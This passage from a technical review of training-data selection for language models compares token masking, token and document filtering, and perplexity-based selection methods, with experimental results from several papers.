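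The scores are also the best each model reached on each test at any point during training. Picking the best of many noisy measurements raises all the averages. A model may also have reached its best scores on different tests at different times, so no single checkpoint necessarily had the average accuracy in the table. Every method was scored this way, so it doesn't clearly favor ESLM, but it makes small gaps harder to trust.

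The entropy version was never behind uniform training in the six settings, although its lead was under 0.1 points in two. The loss version was ahead in four and behind in two. Each gained about 0.3 points on average. A consistent gain of that size could be real, but it is much smaller than the 6.8-point gain that Lin and colleagues reported in their general-purpose run.

Rho-1 fared worse, beating uniform training in three of the six settings and falling slightly behind it on average. This tests excess loss independently but doesn't repeat the main Rho-1 experiments. For the reference model, Bal and colleagues used the last checkpoint of a GPT-2 model they had trained uniformly on the same mix. That is close to the run missing from the Rho-1 paper, and the result supports the view that most of Rho-1's gains came from the curated text, though these models were far smaller and were trained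 from scratch.

### What selection costs in time

ESLM's clearest advantage is in the number of arithmetic operations it needs to reach a given loss. At 124 million parameters, Bal and colleagues compared several methods by the operations they needed to reach a validation loss of 2.60:

| Method | Operations, compared with uniform training |
|---|---|
| ESLM, loss version | −16% |
| ESLM, dropping sequences only | −15% |
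| ESLM, masking tokens only | −2% |
| Always removing the lowest tenth by a fixed score | −2% |
| Rho-1 | +12% |
| Random selection | +298% |

Nearly all of the saving came from dropping whole sequences. Masking tokens contributed only one or two percentage points, so the experiment gives little evidence that token-level selection makes training much more efficient.

Random selection did so badly that the result is hard to interpret. Masking a random tenth of the tokens should slow learning by about a tenth. Needing four times the compute suggests that the random rule either dropped a much larger share or disrupted training in some other way. Rho-1 may have had a small benefit despite using more compute overall. Running a reference model of the same size adds about a third to the compute for each training step, so a total increase of only 12 percent implies that Rho-1 reached the target loss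 in fewer steps.

The saving in operations didn't shorten training. On four A100 processors, uniform training reached the target in 5.3 hours, ESLM's loss version in 9.9, its entropy version in 11.7 and Rho-1 in 17.9. Storing the reference losses beforehand would have reduced Rho-1's time, but Bal and colleagues ran the reference model during training.

Masking saves so little computation because later predictions still depend on the masked tokens. A training step has a forward pass, which computes the predictions, and a backward pass, which computes how each parameter affected the loss and takes about twice as much computation. The forward pass has to include the masked tokens as context. Most of the backward pass has to include them too, because the model's internal representations of those tokens affected later predictions that contribute to the loss. The masked tokens' own predictions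 don't contribute, so training can skip the work that served only those predictions, mostly in the last layer and the final step that produces probabilities.

Even that work is hard to skip in practice, because graphics processors get their speed from multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, and masked tokens leave scattered gaps in those blocks. Dropping a whole sequence avoids both problems, since nothing in the other sequences depends on it.

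Bal and colleagues attribute ESLM's long running time to this mismatch between irregular computation and present hardware. They report that ESLM kept the processors busy 91 to 93 percent of the time, against 96 percent for uniform training. That difference could explain a delay of a few percent, but ESLM's loss version took almost twice as long despite using 16 percent fewer operations. The processors must have worked much less efficiently while they were busy, and better software might recover some of that time. Until it does, a developer who pays for processors by the hour would do better to train uniformly for longer.

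### Selecting tokens during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data usually consists of prompts and responses, and the model trains only on the tokens in the responses. The datasets are small, so the compute needed to score tokens matters less than in pretraining.

Pang and colleagues adapted Rho-1's approach to fine-tuning in 2025 with a method called Token Cleaning. According to *ssToken*, the method has a fixed-model version and one they call self-evolving, and they found that the reference model's performance strongly affects how well selection works. That fits the Rho-1 results, in which the gains shrank without curated reference data.

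*ssToken* dispenses with the separate reference model. It compares the model in training with an earlier copy of itself, usually the model before fine-tuning:

retrospective excess loss = loss of the earlier copy − loss of the current model

A high score means that the model has improved on a token since fine-tuning began. Both copies are identical at first, so the earliest choices are nearly random. When the model learns a token, its current loss falls, which lowers the token's rank in Rho-1 but raises its score here. The rule may therefore keep selecting tokens that the model has just learned. The paper proposes, as an option, replacing the old copy with a more recent one from time to time, which would reduce this problem.

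The method adds a second score that doesn't depend on loss. When a model processes a response token, its attention mechanism assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and the score is the total weight on the prompt. The method assumes that a token with a high score is probably relevant to the task, even if its loss is unremarkable. By default, the two scores count equally.

*ssToken* reports gains of up to 4.3 percent over ordinary fine-tuning and up to 2.8 percent over earlier token-selection methods, on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. These are the best cases, so typical gains must be smaller. The experiments show some benefit in models larger than any in the Rho-1 paper, but only for fine-tuning. The pretraining experiments of Bal and colleagues stopped at 1.5 billion parameters.

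Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, masked the kind of token that ESLM's entropy version favors. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 3,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems, then trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. This works only if the attempts vary enough for some to succeed, and Liu and colleagues feared that copying 3,000 solutions word for word would make the attempts too similar.

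They therefore masked tokens on which the model's prediction had high entropy and tokens on which it had moved furthest from the original model's prediction. On the masked tokens they added two other training goals, to keep the entropy high and to keep the predictions close to the original model's.

A setting determines the share of tokens in each group. Because the groups overlap only partly, the total share masked is larger. At the recommended setting of 0.2 the overlap they measured implies about 27 percent, and at 0.4 the total must lie between 40 and 80 percent. They tested the 4-billion-parameter model on AIME and AMC, two American mathematics competitions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over 32 attempts:

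| Masking | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 46.3 | 32.1 | 68.7 |
| 0.1 | 46.0 | 32.3 | 68.7 |
| 0.2 | 45.7 | 33.4 | 68.9 |
| 0.3 | 45.2 | 32.5 | 65.6 |
| 0.4 | 35.0 | 24.0 | 58.7 |
| Random 10 percent of tokens | 35.0 | 26.5 | 66.0 |

Moderate masking hardly changed the scores, but heavy masking lowered them greatly. The benefit was clearer in the variety of the model's attempts. With masking at 0.2, the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 63.3 to 68.4 percent, averaged over four competitions. After reinforcement learning, the model that had begun with masked fine-tuning averaged 47.4 percent on single attempts, compared with 45.8 percent for the one that had begun with ordinary fine-tuning. At 8 billion parameters, the averages were 51.1 percent with masking and 48.3 percent without.

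Liu and colleagues combined masking with two extra goals, but they also tested masking alone. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller model averaged 39.4 percent with masking alone, below the 41.0 percent it averaged with ordinary fine-tuning. The larger model averaged 41.3 percent with masking alone, above its 39.1 percent with ordinary fine-tuning.

The random baseline has a similar complication. Masking a random tenth of the tokens lowered the AIME 2024 score by 11 points, as much as the heaviest selective masking did. The researchers conclude that the gain depends on which tokens they mask. But they also applied the two extra goals to the random tokens, which discouraged confident predictions where confidence was justified. That may have done more harm than losing a tenth of the training signal.

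### When opposite rules can both help

Dropping high-loss tokens and dropping low-loss tokens conflict little if each rule drops only a small share, because the model still trains on everything in between. In the Rho-1 runs without curated text, nearly all of the benefit came from dropping the hardest tenth of the tokens. ESLM's token stage drops the easiest 5 to 20 percent. The same model might benefit slightly from both. With larger shares, each rule starts to remove tokens that the model needs, as Liu and colleagues found in the last step from 0.3 to 0.4.

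The amount of noise matters as much. Suppose that all the errors in a dataset fall within the tenth of tokens with the highest loss. Dropping that tenth removes four errors for every good token if errors make up 8 percent of the tokens, but nine good tokens for every error if they make up 1 percent. News headlines with invented facts are like the first case, and a carefully filtered collection may be closer to the second.

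The share of high-loss tokens that a model can learn also changes during training. At the start of pretraining, almost every token has a high loss and most are learnable, so Kang and Hashimoto train on all the data first. An adaptive version of ESLM gradually raises α, the share of tokens it drops, until it settles between 0.1 and 0.2. The OPT experiments suggested that larger models can learn more of the hard tokens, so dropping those tokens should hurt a large model more than a small one.

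In fine-tuning, a strong model may be uncertain about a token because the solution could continue in several equally good ways. A set of three thousand examples contains only one continuation at each point, and training the model to imitate it reduces variety without teaching much. Pretraining data contains many similar contexts with different continuations, so training on uncertain tokens teaches the model how often each continuation occurs.

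Finally, the researchers measured different things. Bal and colleagues emphasised the loss on ordinary text, which includes the unlikely continuations that loss truncation teaches a model to avoid. Kang and Hashimoto asked people to rate headlines, and accepted less diverse headlines in exchange for better ones. That exchange would not have suited Liu and colleagues, who needed diversity for the next stage of training.

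## What remains when a token's loss is removed

Rho-1, ESLM's token stage and most of the fine-tuning methods mask a token's loss but leave the token in the text. The model still reads the token, and what it learns from doing so affects the losses of later tokens. A token therefore has two roles in training. The model learns to predict it as a target and to use it as context for predicting what follows. A token's loss measures only how well the model predicts it, and masking that loss removes only its role as a target.

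The fourth premise, that removing a token's loss removes its effect, is safe only if the token's role as context has little influence on the finished model. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured that influence by using different text for context and for prediction targets.

### Different text for each role

Uniform training uses one sequence of tokens both as the context and as the right answers. Yuan and colleagues split it into a context stream c and a target stream y:

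loss = −Σ ln P(yᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

When both streams contain the original text, this is uniform training. The researchers also prepared a noisy copy, in which wrong tokens took the place of about a tenth of the originals, and trained a model under each of four conditions:

| Condition | Context stream | Target stream |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Original | Original |
| Noise in targets only | Original | Noisy |
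| Noise in context only | Noisy | Original |
| Noise in both | Noisy | Noisy |

Suppose the text is "She poured the coffee into a mug with a chipped handle", and the noisy copy has "bowl" instead of "mug". If only the targets are noisy, the model is trained to predict "bowl", but its context contains "mug" when it predicts "with a chipped handle". If only the context is noisy, the model is trained to predict "mug", but its context contains "bowl" when it predicts the rest of the sentence.

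Yuan and colleagues used two kinds of noise. For random noise, they drew each replacement from the whole vocabulary. For predictable noise, a small pretrained model ranked the possible next tokens, and they drew a whole word from those ranked 10th to 50th. They skipped the top ranks because the original word or a close variant was often among them. Neither method used the text after the replacement.

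A GPT-2-large model trained on clean data had an average loss of 4.0 nats on the original tokens, 6.6 on predictable replacements and 17.4 on random ones. Masking high-loss tokens would therefore easily remove the random noise. The predictable noise would be much harder to separate from clean text, because a model can also have a loss of 6.6 nats on a correct word.

### Damage as a target and as context

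In the main experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) from scratch on 9 billion tokens of web text. They defined damage as the rise in loss on clean held-out text compared with clean training. When the noise entered both roles, random and predictable noise did similar damage, although the losses on the noise tokens themselves differed by almost 11 nats.

Despite that similarity, predictable tokens did less damage than random ones as targets but more as context. When the noise was predictable, the model that had read it did worse than the model that had practised predicting it on 95 percent of about 19,500 stretches of held-out text. When the noise was random, the model that had read it did better on 99.6 percent of them.

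A short calculation helps to explain the damage from noisy targets. If noise replaces a tenth of the targets, a model that learns its training data perfectly gives each token w this probability:

0.9 · p(w) + 0.1 · r(w)

Here p(w) is the true probability of w, and r(w) is the probability that a noisy target is w. The model's loss on clean text can therefore rise by at most −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats. Random noise raises it by nearly that much because the lost probability is spread over some 50,000 tokens. Predictable noise raises the loss less because more of that probability goes to words that are plausible in the context and sometimes do come next.

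The pattern held for SmolLM2 models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, trained from scratch on educational web pages, and for already pretrained Qwen3 models. With a tenth of the tokens replaced, predictable noise used as a target did 0.06 to 0.09 nats less damage than random noise, but used as context it did 0.04 to 0.07 nats more. With 3 percent replaced, the differences shrank to 0.03 and 0.01 nats. Yuan and colleagues repeated two settings with three random seeds and got the same reversal every time.

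### Fit with the text before and after

A predictable replacement fits the text before it, but it fits the text after it only by chance. To find out which relation matters, Yuan and colleagues varied the two separately. In the coffee sentence, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Fits "with a chipped handle" | Doesn't fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely after "She poured the coffee into a" | jug | bowl |
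| Unlikely there | suitcase | parliament |

A small language model computed each candidate's probability given the preceding text, and then its own loss on the next 16 tokens with the candidate in place. The researchers chose candidates of similar overall frequency so that rare words wouldn't distort the comparison. They trained a SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion parameters on each combination, once with the noise in the targets and once with it in the context.

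As targets, likely words did less damage than unlikely ones, and the difference was about the same whether or not the following text fitted. As context, likely words did slightly less damage than unlikely ones when the following text fitted, and more when it didn't. In the example, "bowl" would be worse context than "parliament". A plausible reason is that a model can learn to ignore a word that is obviously out of place, but nothing in the preceding text shows that "bowl" is wrong.

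The loss on a replacement token depended on how well it fit the preceding text and was nearly the same whatever followed, so a score computed only from that loss could not have identified the tokens that did the most damage as context for later tokens.

Text written by a language model has a similar property, because the model chooses each token to fit the text so far. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-2 continue human text for 32 tokens and then switched back to the original. When the model always chose its most probable token, the generated text had an average loss of only 1.2 nats, but it raised the loss on the next human token by 9.6 nats. Random tokens there raised it by 6.4. In training, too, generated text did less damage than random tokens when used as a target, but more when used as context.

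These results don't show that synthetic documents are bad training data, because such documents rarely switch back to human text mid-sentence. With the noise in both roles, generated text also did less damage overall than random tokens.

### Masking noise and marking it

Yuan and colleagues next tested whether a developer who knew exactly which tokens were predictable replacements could reduce the damage by masking their losses. Masking increased the damage to GPT-2 by 13 percent and hardly changed the damage to SmolLM2.

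They then used the same information differently, as what they call a reliability flag. The program keeps every token and its loss, but adds one of two learned vectors to each token's input, depending on whether the token is reliable. The model predicts a token before it receives that token's flag, so the flag can affect only later predictions. At test time, the program marks every token as reliable.

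The flag undid 39 percent of the damage in GPT-2 and 41 percent in SmolLM2. The same number of flags placed on random tokens in GPT-2 undid none. Information about where the noise was could therefore help, provided the model could use it when reading the noisy tokens.

The mask's failure is surprising because predictable noise did some damage as a target, and a mask should undo at least that part. But the mask also removes about a tenth of the model's prediction practice. The replacements came from a trained model's list of plausible words, so predicting them may have taught the new model something useful, even though they were wrong. The comparison covers only predictable noise. Masking might do better against random noise, which did more of its damage as a target.

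### From artificial noise to web pages

The experiments show that a bad token can still do harm when its loss is masked. They don't show how much this matters for the tokens that Rho-1 masks, because noise on real web pages differs from artificial noise in several ways.

Replacing "mug" with "bowl" destroys information that the rest of the sentence depends on. A timestamp on a web page doesn't replace any of the text, and the article below it would usually read the same with a different time. The model can learn to ignore timestamps, in which case masking their losses may remove most of their effect.

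Errors on real pages also tend to be followed by text that is consistent with them. An author who gets a date wrong will often draw conclusions from the wrong date. In the experiment with four combinations, a likely word did relatively little damage as context when the following text fitted it. The harm from a false page may come more from the model learning to predict its false claims than from having them as context, and a mask could prevent that learning.

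Yuan and colleagues scattered single wrong tokens evenly through the text, but unwanted text such as menus, advertisements and lists of dates comes in blocks. They also knew exactly which tokens were wrong, while a developer would have to rely on a classifier that sometimes flagged good ones. They measured loss on held-out text after at most 10 billion tokens of training, so the effect on downstream accuracy is unknown.

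### Learning from masked text

A developer may want a model to learn from tokens it is never trained to predict. A moderation tool, for example, has to recognise insults without producing them. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used loss masking for this purpose in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. A model has to take account of an insult to predict a calm reply to it, even if its loss on the insult doesn't count.

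The researchers continued pretraining OLMo 1B, an open model whose original data had been filtered for toxicity. About 5 percent of the 4 billion new tokens came from toxic Reddit documents, and they masked every sentence that a classifier rated as possibly or definitely toxic. They then tested how well a simple classifier could use each model's internal activity to tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

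Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences didn't improve this score, but training with the toxic sentences present and masked did. That model outperformed one trained on the toxic sentences in the usual way, and it produced less toxic text. Masking removed much of the unwanted behavior but still let the model learn from the masked text. By the same reasoning, the rising loss on Rho-1's unselected tokens doesn't show that the model stopped using them as context.

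*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes another use of the separation. The researchers inserted a special marker into training text and masked its loss everywhere, so that the model learned to respond to the marker without learning to produce it. After fine-tuning on risky advice, this model was much safer than an otherwise identical one trained without the mask. The researchers report that the reason is still poorly understood.

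### Labelling tokens by topic

Rathi and Radford select tokens by subject. They want to keep a model from acquiring a dangerous capability, such as helping to make biological weapons, without weakening related abilities. Their experiments used medicine as a stand-in for the dangerous subject and biology as the related subject to preserve.

They first had to identify which tokens were medical. They started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of content. Other language models then described each feature and selected the ones related to medicine, leaving about 600.

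A token counted as medical if at least two of these features activated on it at four or more standard deviations above average. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the medical features, so that it would cover a whole phrase like "insert the catheter" and not just its last word.

This procedure requires a model with 9 billion parameters, which would take too much compute to run on a whole pretraining collection. Rathi and Radford therefore used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a classifier that needs much less compute. It combines two small language models, one that processes text from left to right and one that processes it from right to left. The classifier needs context from both sides because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program.

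The classifier agreed fairly well with the original labels on web pages, with an F1 score of 0.89 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are medical with the share of medical tokens that the classifier flags. Classifiers trained on less detailed labels, for whole sentences or documents, were only slightly worse at filtering.

### Masking compared with removal

Rathi and Radford tried masking the medical tokens, which the model could still read, and removing them from the text. The difference between the two results gives an idea of what a model learns from masked tokens as context.

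The clearest evidence comes from attempts to restore the missing knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned each filtered model on medical papers until its loss on such text matched that of an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with removal needed about four times as many tokens as one trained with masking, so the masked model had evidently kept something that made medicine easier to learn. But it still needed twice as much fine-tuning as a model trained without the medical documents, so masking had removed a good deal.

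Masking can also distort what the model learns to produce, because the model is trained to predict only the unmasked tokens. When asked how adults get botulism, one model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. A single answer can't prove where the mistake came from, but one would expect this kind of mistake from a model that was given text about diseases as input but trained to predict only non-medical text. Rathi and Radford intended their filter to reduce medical accuracy, but a developer who masks tokens to improve a model would want to avoid that loss.

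Marking is an alternative here too. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes training a model to give hazardous answers when a marker is present and to refuse when it is absent. The knowledge stays in the model, so the safeguard works only if users cannot supply the marker.

### Filtering tokens or whole documents

Medical tokens are spread through ordinary web pages. In the collection that Rathi and Radford used, only about 23 percent of documents had no medical tokens. Their document classifier labelled 18 percent of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still misses medical sentences in other documents.

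The researchers trained 521-million-parameter models on data with 3 to 50 percent of the tokens filtered out. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology than document filtering did.

They also trained models of different sizes and estimated, for each one, how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the factor was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal, and both factors grew with model size. The higher figure requires some caution because it relies on extending the trend to models smaller than any in the comparison. Compute rises roughly with the square of model size in these experiments, so the smallest model, with 61 million parameters, used only about 900 times less compute than the largest.

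Masking most directly affects loss on medical text, so Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models on exam questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, but about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) independently compared token filtering with document filtering, using removal for the tokens. In its billion-parameter models, token filtering raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 3.04, against 1.27 for document filtering, and the loss on biology answers by 1.01, against 0.44. Under either filter, the loss rose about three times as much for medicine as for biology, so token filtering seems to have the same effect as document filtering, but more strongly. Rathi and Radford's results favoured token filtering when the filters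 were adjusted to produce equal medical loss. *DETER* didn't make that adjustment, so the two results are compatible.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that their classifier finds tokens related to medical knowledge, while they want to remove whatever gives a model medical capability. A passage on statistics might help a model interpret a clinical trial even if it contains no medical terms. They found that the classifier's labels worked well as a substitute in their experiments, but they warn that it could miss influential tokens. Much larger models might learn a capability from the few examples it misses.

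### Content labels and loss

A content label records something a person can check, such as whether a phrase is about medicine. Loss doesn't reveal the topic, because a model may have low loss on one medical phrase and high loss on another. But the label doesn't show whether the model has already learned the phrase or could learn it, which Rho-1 uses loss to estimate.

Loss can sometimes replace a content label. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) uses loss to find private information such as passwords. Its reference model was not trained on the private data, so it has a high loss on those tokens. The method masks short stretches of text whose average loss is above a cut-off. This is almost the reverse of Rho-1, which favors tokens that its reference model predicts well.

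Researchers fine-tuned a model on code containing invented private values, each repeated in a hundred examples. An attacker who had the first three quarters of a value could recover the rest in 66 percent of cases without masking, but in only 2 percent with the strictest masking cut-off. Masking the same number of random tokens didn't help.

The fourth premise nearly holds here. A random password is unrelated to the text around it, so once the program masks nearly every copy, the model has little other chance to learn it. Tyagi and colleagues still caution that a model might learn a masked secret from context or repeated exposure.

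They also measured how often loss ranked a piece of unwanted text above a piece of other text, where guessing would score 0.5:

| Text to find | Score |
|---|---|
| Useless code inserted to manipulate a model | 0.99 |
| Invented private values in code | 0.88 |
| Credentials in code | 0.80 |
| Personal information in general text | 0.66 |
| Insecure code | 0.66 |
| Fabricated citations | 0.50 |

Scoring details vary from row to row, but the range of results is wide enough to be informative. Loss identifies unwanted text when that text looks strange in its surroundings. It was no better than guessing at telling fabricated citations from real ones, because the two look alike. At detecting personal information in general text, a classifier trained for the purpose reached an F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.28 for loss.

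A second reference model can make loss more specific to a topic. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes training one reference model to be unsafe and another to be useful, then scoring each token by the difference between their losses. The score depends on how the two models' training data differ, so it can serve as a content label without anyone labelling individual tokens.

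## Choosing whole documents by loss

Dropping a whole document avoids the main weakness of masking, because it removes the text as well as its loss. Loss may also be a more reliable guide for choosing documents than for choosing tokens, because a document's loss is an average over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

### What averaging removes and what it hides

Averaging loss over many tokens removes most of the randomness in the loss on each one. When the next token is A, B or C with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a perfect model has an expected loss of 0.80 nats, and the standard deviation of its loss on one token is 0.70. Over 1,000 tokens in contexts like this one, the standard deviation of the average is 0.02.

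The average still combines entropy with the model's error, however, and a longer document doesn't separate them. Averaging also hides where in the document the loss occurs. Take two invented pages of 1,000 tokens each:

| Page | Harder tokens | Easier tokens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus timetable | 500 minute values (00 to 59, one token each) at 4.1 nats | 500 hours, labels and punctuation marks at 0.3 nats | 2.2 nats |
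| Proof | 100 tokens in the key steps at 4.9 nats | 900 other tokens at 1.9 nats | 2.2 nats |

The timetable and the proof both have a perplexity of about 9, so a perplexity filter would keep both or drop both. But training on many more timetables would still leave the model with a loss of 2.2 nats on a new one, because it already predicts the layout well and the minutes are unpredictable. Training on many proofs that use the same method might reduce its loss on the key steps of a new proof from 4.9 to 2.9 nats.

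A reference model that knew the method would therefore show a difference between the pages. But averaging over the whole page shrinks the 2-nat gap on the key steps to 0.2 nats. If the proof had ten decisive tokens instead of 100, the average gap would be 0.02 nats, which is easy to miss.

### Resemblance to Wikipedia

In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) used perplexity to sort the web pages in Common Crawl. For each of 48 languages, they trained a simple model on Wikipedia that predicts each token from the four before it. They calculated each page's perplexity under that model and split the pages into three equal groups, called the head, middle and tail. Pages in the head had the lowest perplexity and so most resembled Wikipedia.

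To check the ranking, they trained word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, on each group and tested them on word analogies. In English, accuracy was 77.9 percent for the head, 74.2 for the middle and 62.0 for the tail. The order was the same in Polish, with scores of 65.3, 62.8 and 59.9. Very high perplexity was therefore a useful sign of poor training text in an unfiltered crawl.

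The tail also contained good text with a vocabulary unlike Wikipedia's, such as conversational blog comments and posts on specialised forums. Wenzek and colleagues decided not to delete anything by perplexity, because some of that text might suit particular uses. *CCMatrix* (2019), a paper on finding translated sentences on the web, describes following the same pipeline but keeping only documents with low perplexity.

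### Easy, middling and hard documents

If the reference model is trained on the same kind of text it scores, perplexity measures how difficult a document is rather than how closely it resembles a chosen source. Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, tested this kind of score on 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl that had already been through basic filters. They trained models with 124 million parameters on documents from the lowest, middle or highest part of the perplexity range. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so those with less data repeated it more often.

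Text in the middle of the perplexity range worked best, and the lowest-perplexity text worked worst. With a 52-billion-parameter reference model, keeping the middle half gave a test perplexity 0.97 percent lower than training on everything, or about 0.01 nats of loss. That is a very small gain for a reference model about 400 times larger than the model being trained. The 52-billion-parameter reference also beat the best result from a 124-million-parameter reference by 2.2 percent, which implies that selecting with the smaller reference was worse than not selecting at all.

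Marion and colleagues also ranked text by its average error norm, the measure that Li and colleagues applied to single tokens. Pruning this way did no better than random pruning on test perplexity. But when models were fine-tuned on six language-understanding tasks, the highest published score on each task came from a model pretrained on text pruned by error norm. Some of the leads were small, and each score was the best of several settings. Still, the best method on these tasks differed from the one that lowered perplexity most.

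Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, therefore judged selection by downstream accuracy. They trained reference models with 125 million parameters and used them to prune two collections. The Pile combines 22 sources, with about 16 percent general web text, while 81 percent of Dolma comes from Common Crawl. They then trained billion-parameter models on half of each collection and tested them on 33 tasks, rescaling the scores so that guessing earned zero:

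| Documents kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| All (no pruning) | 13.7 | 13.8 |
| Half with the lowest perplexity | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| Middle half | 13.5 | 15.4 |
| Half with the highest perplexity | 15.6 | 14.5 |

All of these models trained on the same number of tokens and had enough data to avoid repetition, so the unpruned runs amount to random selection. Selecting by perplexity beat random selection on both collections, but only with the right part of the perplexity range. The middle half was best for Dolma and slightly worse than random for the Pile. A developer has to train some models to find out which part to keep, although Ankner and colleagues found that the best choice for a 1-billion-parameter model also helped a 3-billion-parameter one.

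The results on the Pile may owe more to the mix of sources than to the choice of individual documents. Keeping the high-perplexity half nearly doubled the share of two web collections and cut the shares of medical papers, ArXiv and GitHub by at least a factor of three. Code and formal writing are often easy to predict, so their perplexity is low. Selecting by perplexity therefore partly meant selecting by source, and a developer could have changed the mix of sources directly. At 3 billion parameters, the average score on the Pile rose from 18.6 to 20.7, but the score for arithmetic and logic fell from 4.9 to 2.9, which fits this explanation.

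Pruning also made the models worse at predicting text from the original collection. On the Pile, test perplexity rose from 7.8 to 8.5, even though downstream accuracy improved. Marion and colleagues had relied on test perplexity, which would have ranked the pruned training set below the original.

These experiments used short training runs by current standards. When Ankner and colleagues trained for five times as long, the gain from pruning hardly changed on the Pile but fell from 1.5 points to 0.8 on Dolma. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* later found that long enough training could remove the benefit of filtering altogether. The ESLM experiments of 2025, however, support discarding the easiest text, because most of the saving came from dropping whole low-scoring sequences.

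### A loss difference for documents

Moore and Lewis had shown in 2010 that the difference between two models' losses selects sentences better than one model's loss. Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CoLoR-Filter*, applied the idea to pretraining with neural language models. They trained a model on 3.1 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and fine-tuned a copy of it on a small sample of the text they were targeting. Each stretch of web text d then received this score:

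score(d) = loss of the fine-tuned copy on d − loss of the original model on d

The method keeps the text with the lowest scores. Unlike Rho-1, it uses two fixed models, so a developer can score the whole collection in parallel before training begins.

The derivation starts from the same symmetry of information as RHO-LOSS, but for a whole set of documents S and target text T:

ln P(T | S) − ln P(T) = ln P(S | T) − ln P(S)

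The left side is how much better a model would predict T after learning S. Brandfonbrener and colleagues approximated the right side with their two models. Because neither model changes during selection, the right side becomes a sum of separate document scores. The approximation makes the method practical, but the method no longer favors variety. Two copies of an excellent page would get the same score, although the model would learn very little from the second. The researchers relied on C4's earlier deduplication to limit this problem.

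In one experiment, the target text was 7.4 million tokens of questions and correct answers from the training sets of eight multiple-choice tasks. The researchers kept one sixteenth of the text they scored and trained models with 150 million parameters on 3.1 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on held-out questions from the same tasks:

| Selection method | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
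| Random | 46.3 |
| Loss of the fine-tuned copy alone | 46.0 |
| DSIR, which compares counts of short word sequences | 48.3 |
| CoLoR-Filter | 49.1 |
| Random, with eight times as many tokens | 47.1 |

Choosing text with a low loss under the fine-tuned copy was no better than choosing at random. Subtracting the original model's loss from that loss produced a gain of 2.8 points, but DSIR gained 2.0 points without any language model. Much of the benefit evidently comes from matching web text to the target tasks, which can be done without using loss.

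The gain depends on the target differing from the collection. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues made C4 itself the target, CoLoR-Filter gave no improvement over random selection. A version of RHO-LOSS helped slightly, but scoring the text took far more computation than it saved. This agrees with the pretraining tests by Kaddour and colleagues, in which a reference model trained on the same kind of text brought no benefit.

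*CoLoR-Filter* also includes a comparison missing from the Rho-1 paper. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained models on the target text, so that every model had access to it. The model pretrained on selected text then scored 54.3 percent, and the one pretrained on random text scored 51.8. Fine-tuning shrank the gap only from 2.8 points to 2.5, whereas it removed about 70 percent of Rho-1's advantage. The experiments differ in many ways, but this is better evidence that selected web text can add something the target text doesn't supply.

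The second of those models is also equivalent to the fine-tuned copy that guided the selection. Before its own fine-tuning, the model trained on selected text scored 49.1 percent, below that copy's 51.8 percent. Selection alone was therefore worse than training on the target text, but combining the two worked well.

The selected text also helped a larger model, with 1.2 billion parameters. It needed about 3 billion selected tokens to match the task accuracy of one trained on 25 billion random tokens. Total computation fell by a smaller factor, about 2.7, because two models had to score sixteen tokens for every one kept.

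### Losses from ninety models

Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, used loss without training any language models of their own. They took 90 public models and measured each one's loss on text from tens of thousands of websites. For each website, they asked whether the models that predicted its text well also did well on a benchmark. The website's score is a sum over pairs of models k and l:

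score = Σ sign(error_k − error_l) · (rank of loss_k − rank of loss_l)

Error is the share of benchmark questions a model gets wrong, and rank 1 is the lowest loss on the website. An invented example with three models shows how the score works:

| Model | Benchmark error | Loss on a science site | Loss on a gossip site |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

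Both sites have an average loss of 0.8, but the pattern of loss across models distinguishes them. On the science site, the models' losses are in the same order as their errors. If each pair of models counts once, the differences in rank are 1, 2 and 1, which add up to a score of 4. On the gossip site, the differences are −2, −1 and 1, for a score of −2.

Thrush and colleagues select websites in order of score, using each page once, until they have enough tokens. They justify this with a model in which benchmark error rises with a weighted sum of the losses on different websites. If that model is right, no weight is negative, and a developer samples websites in proportion to their weights, then lowering the pretraining loss also lowers the expected benchmark error.

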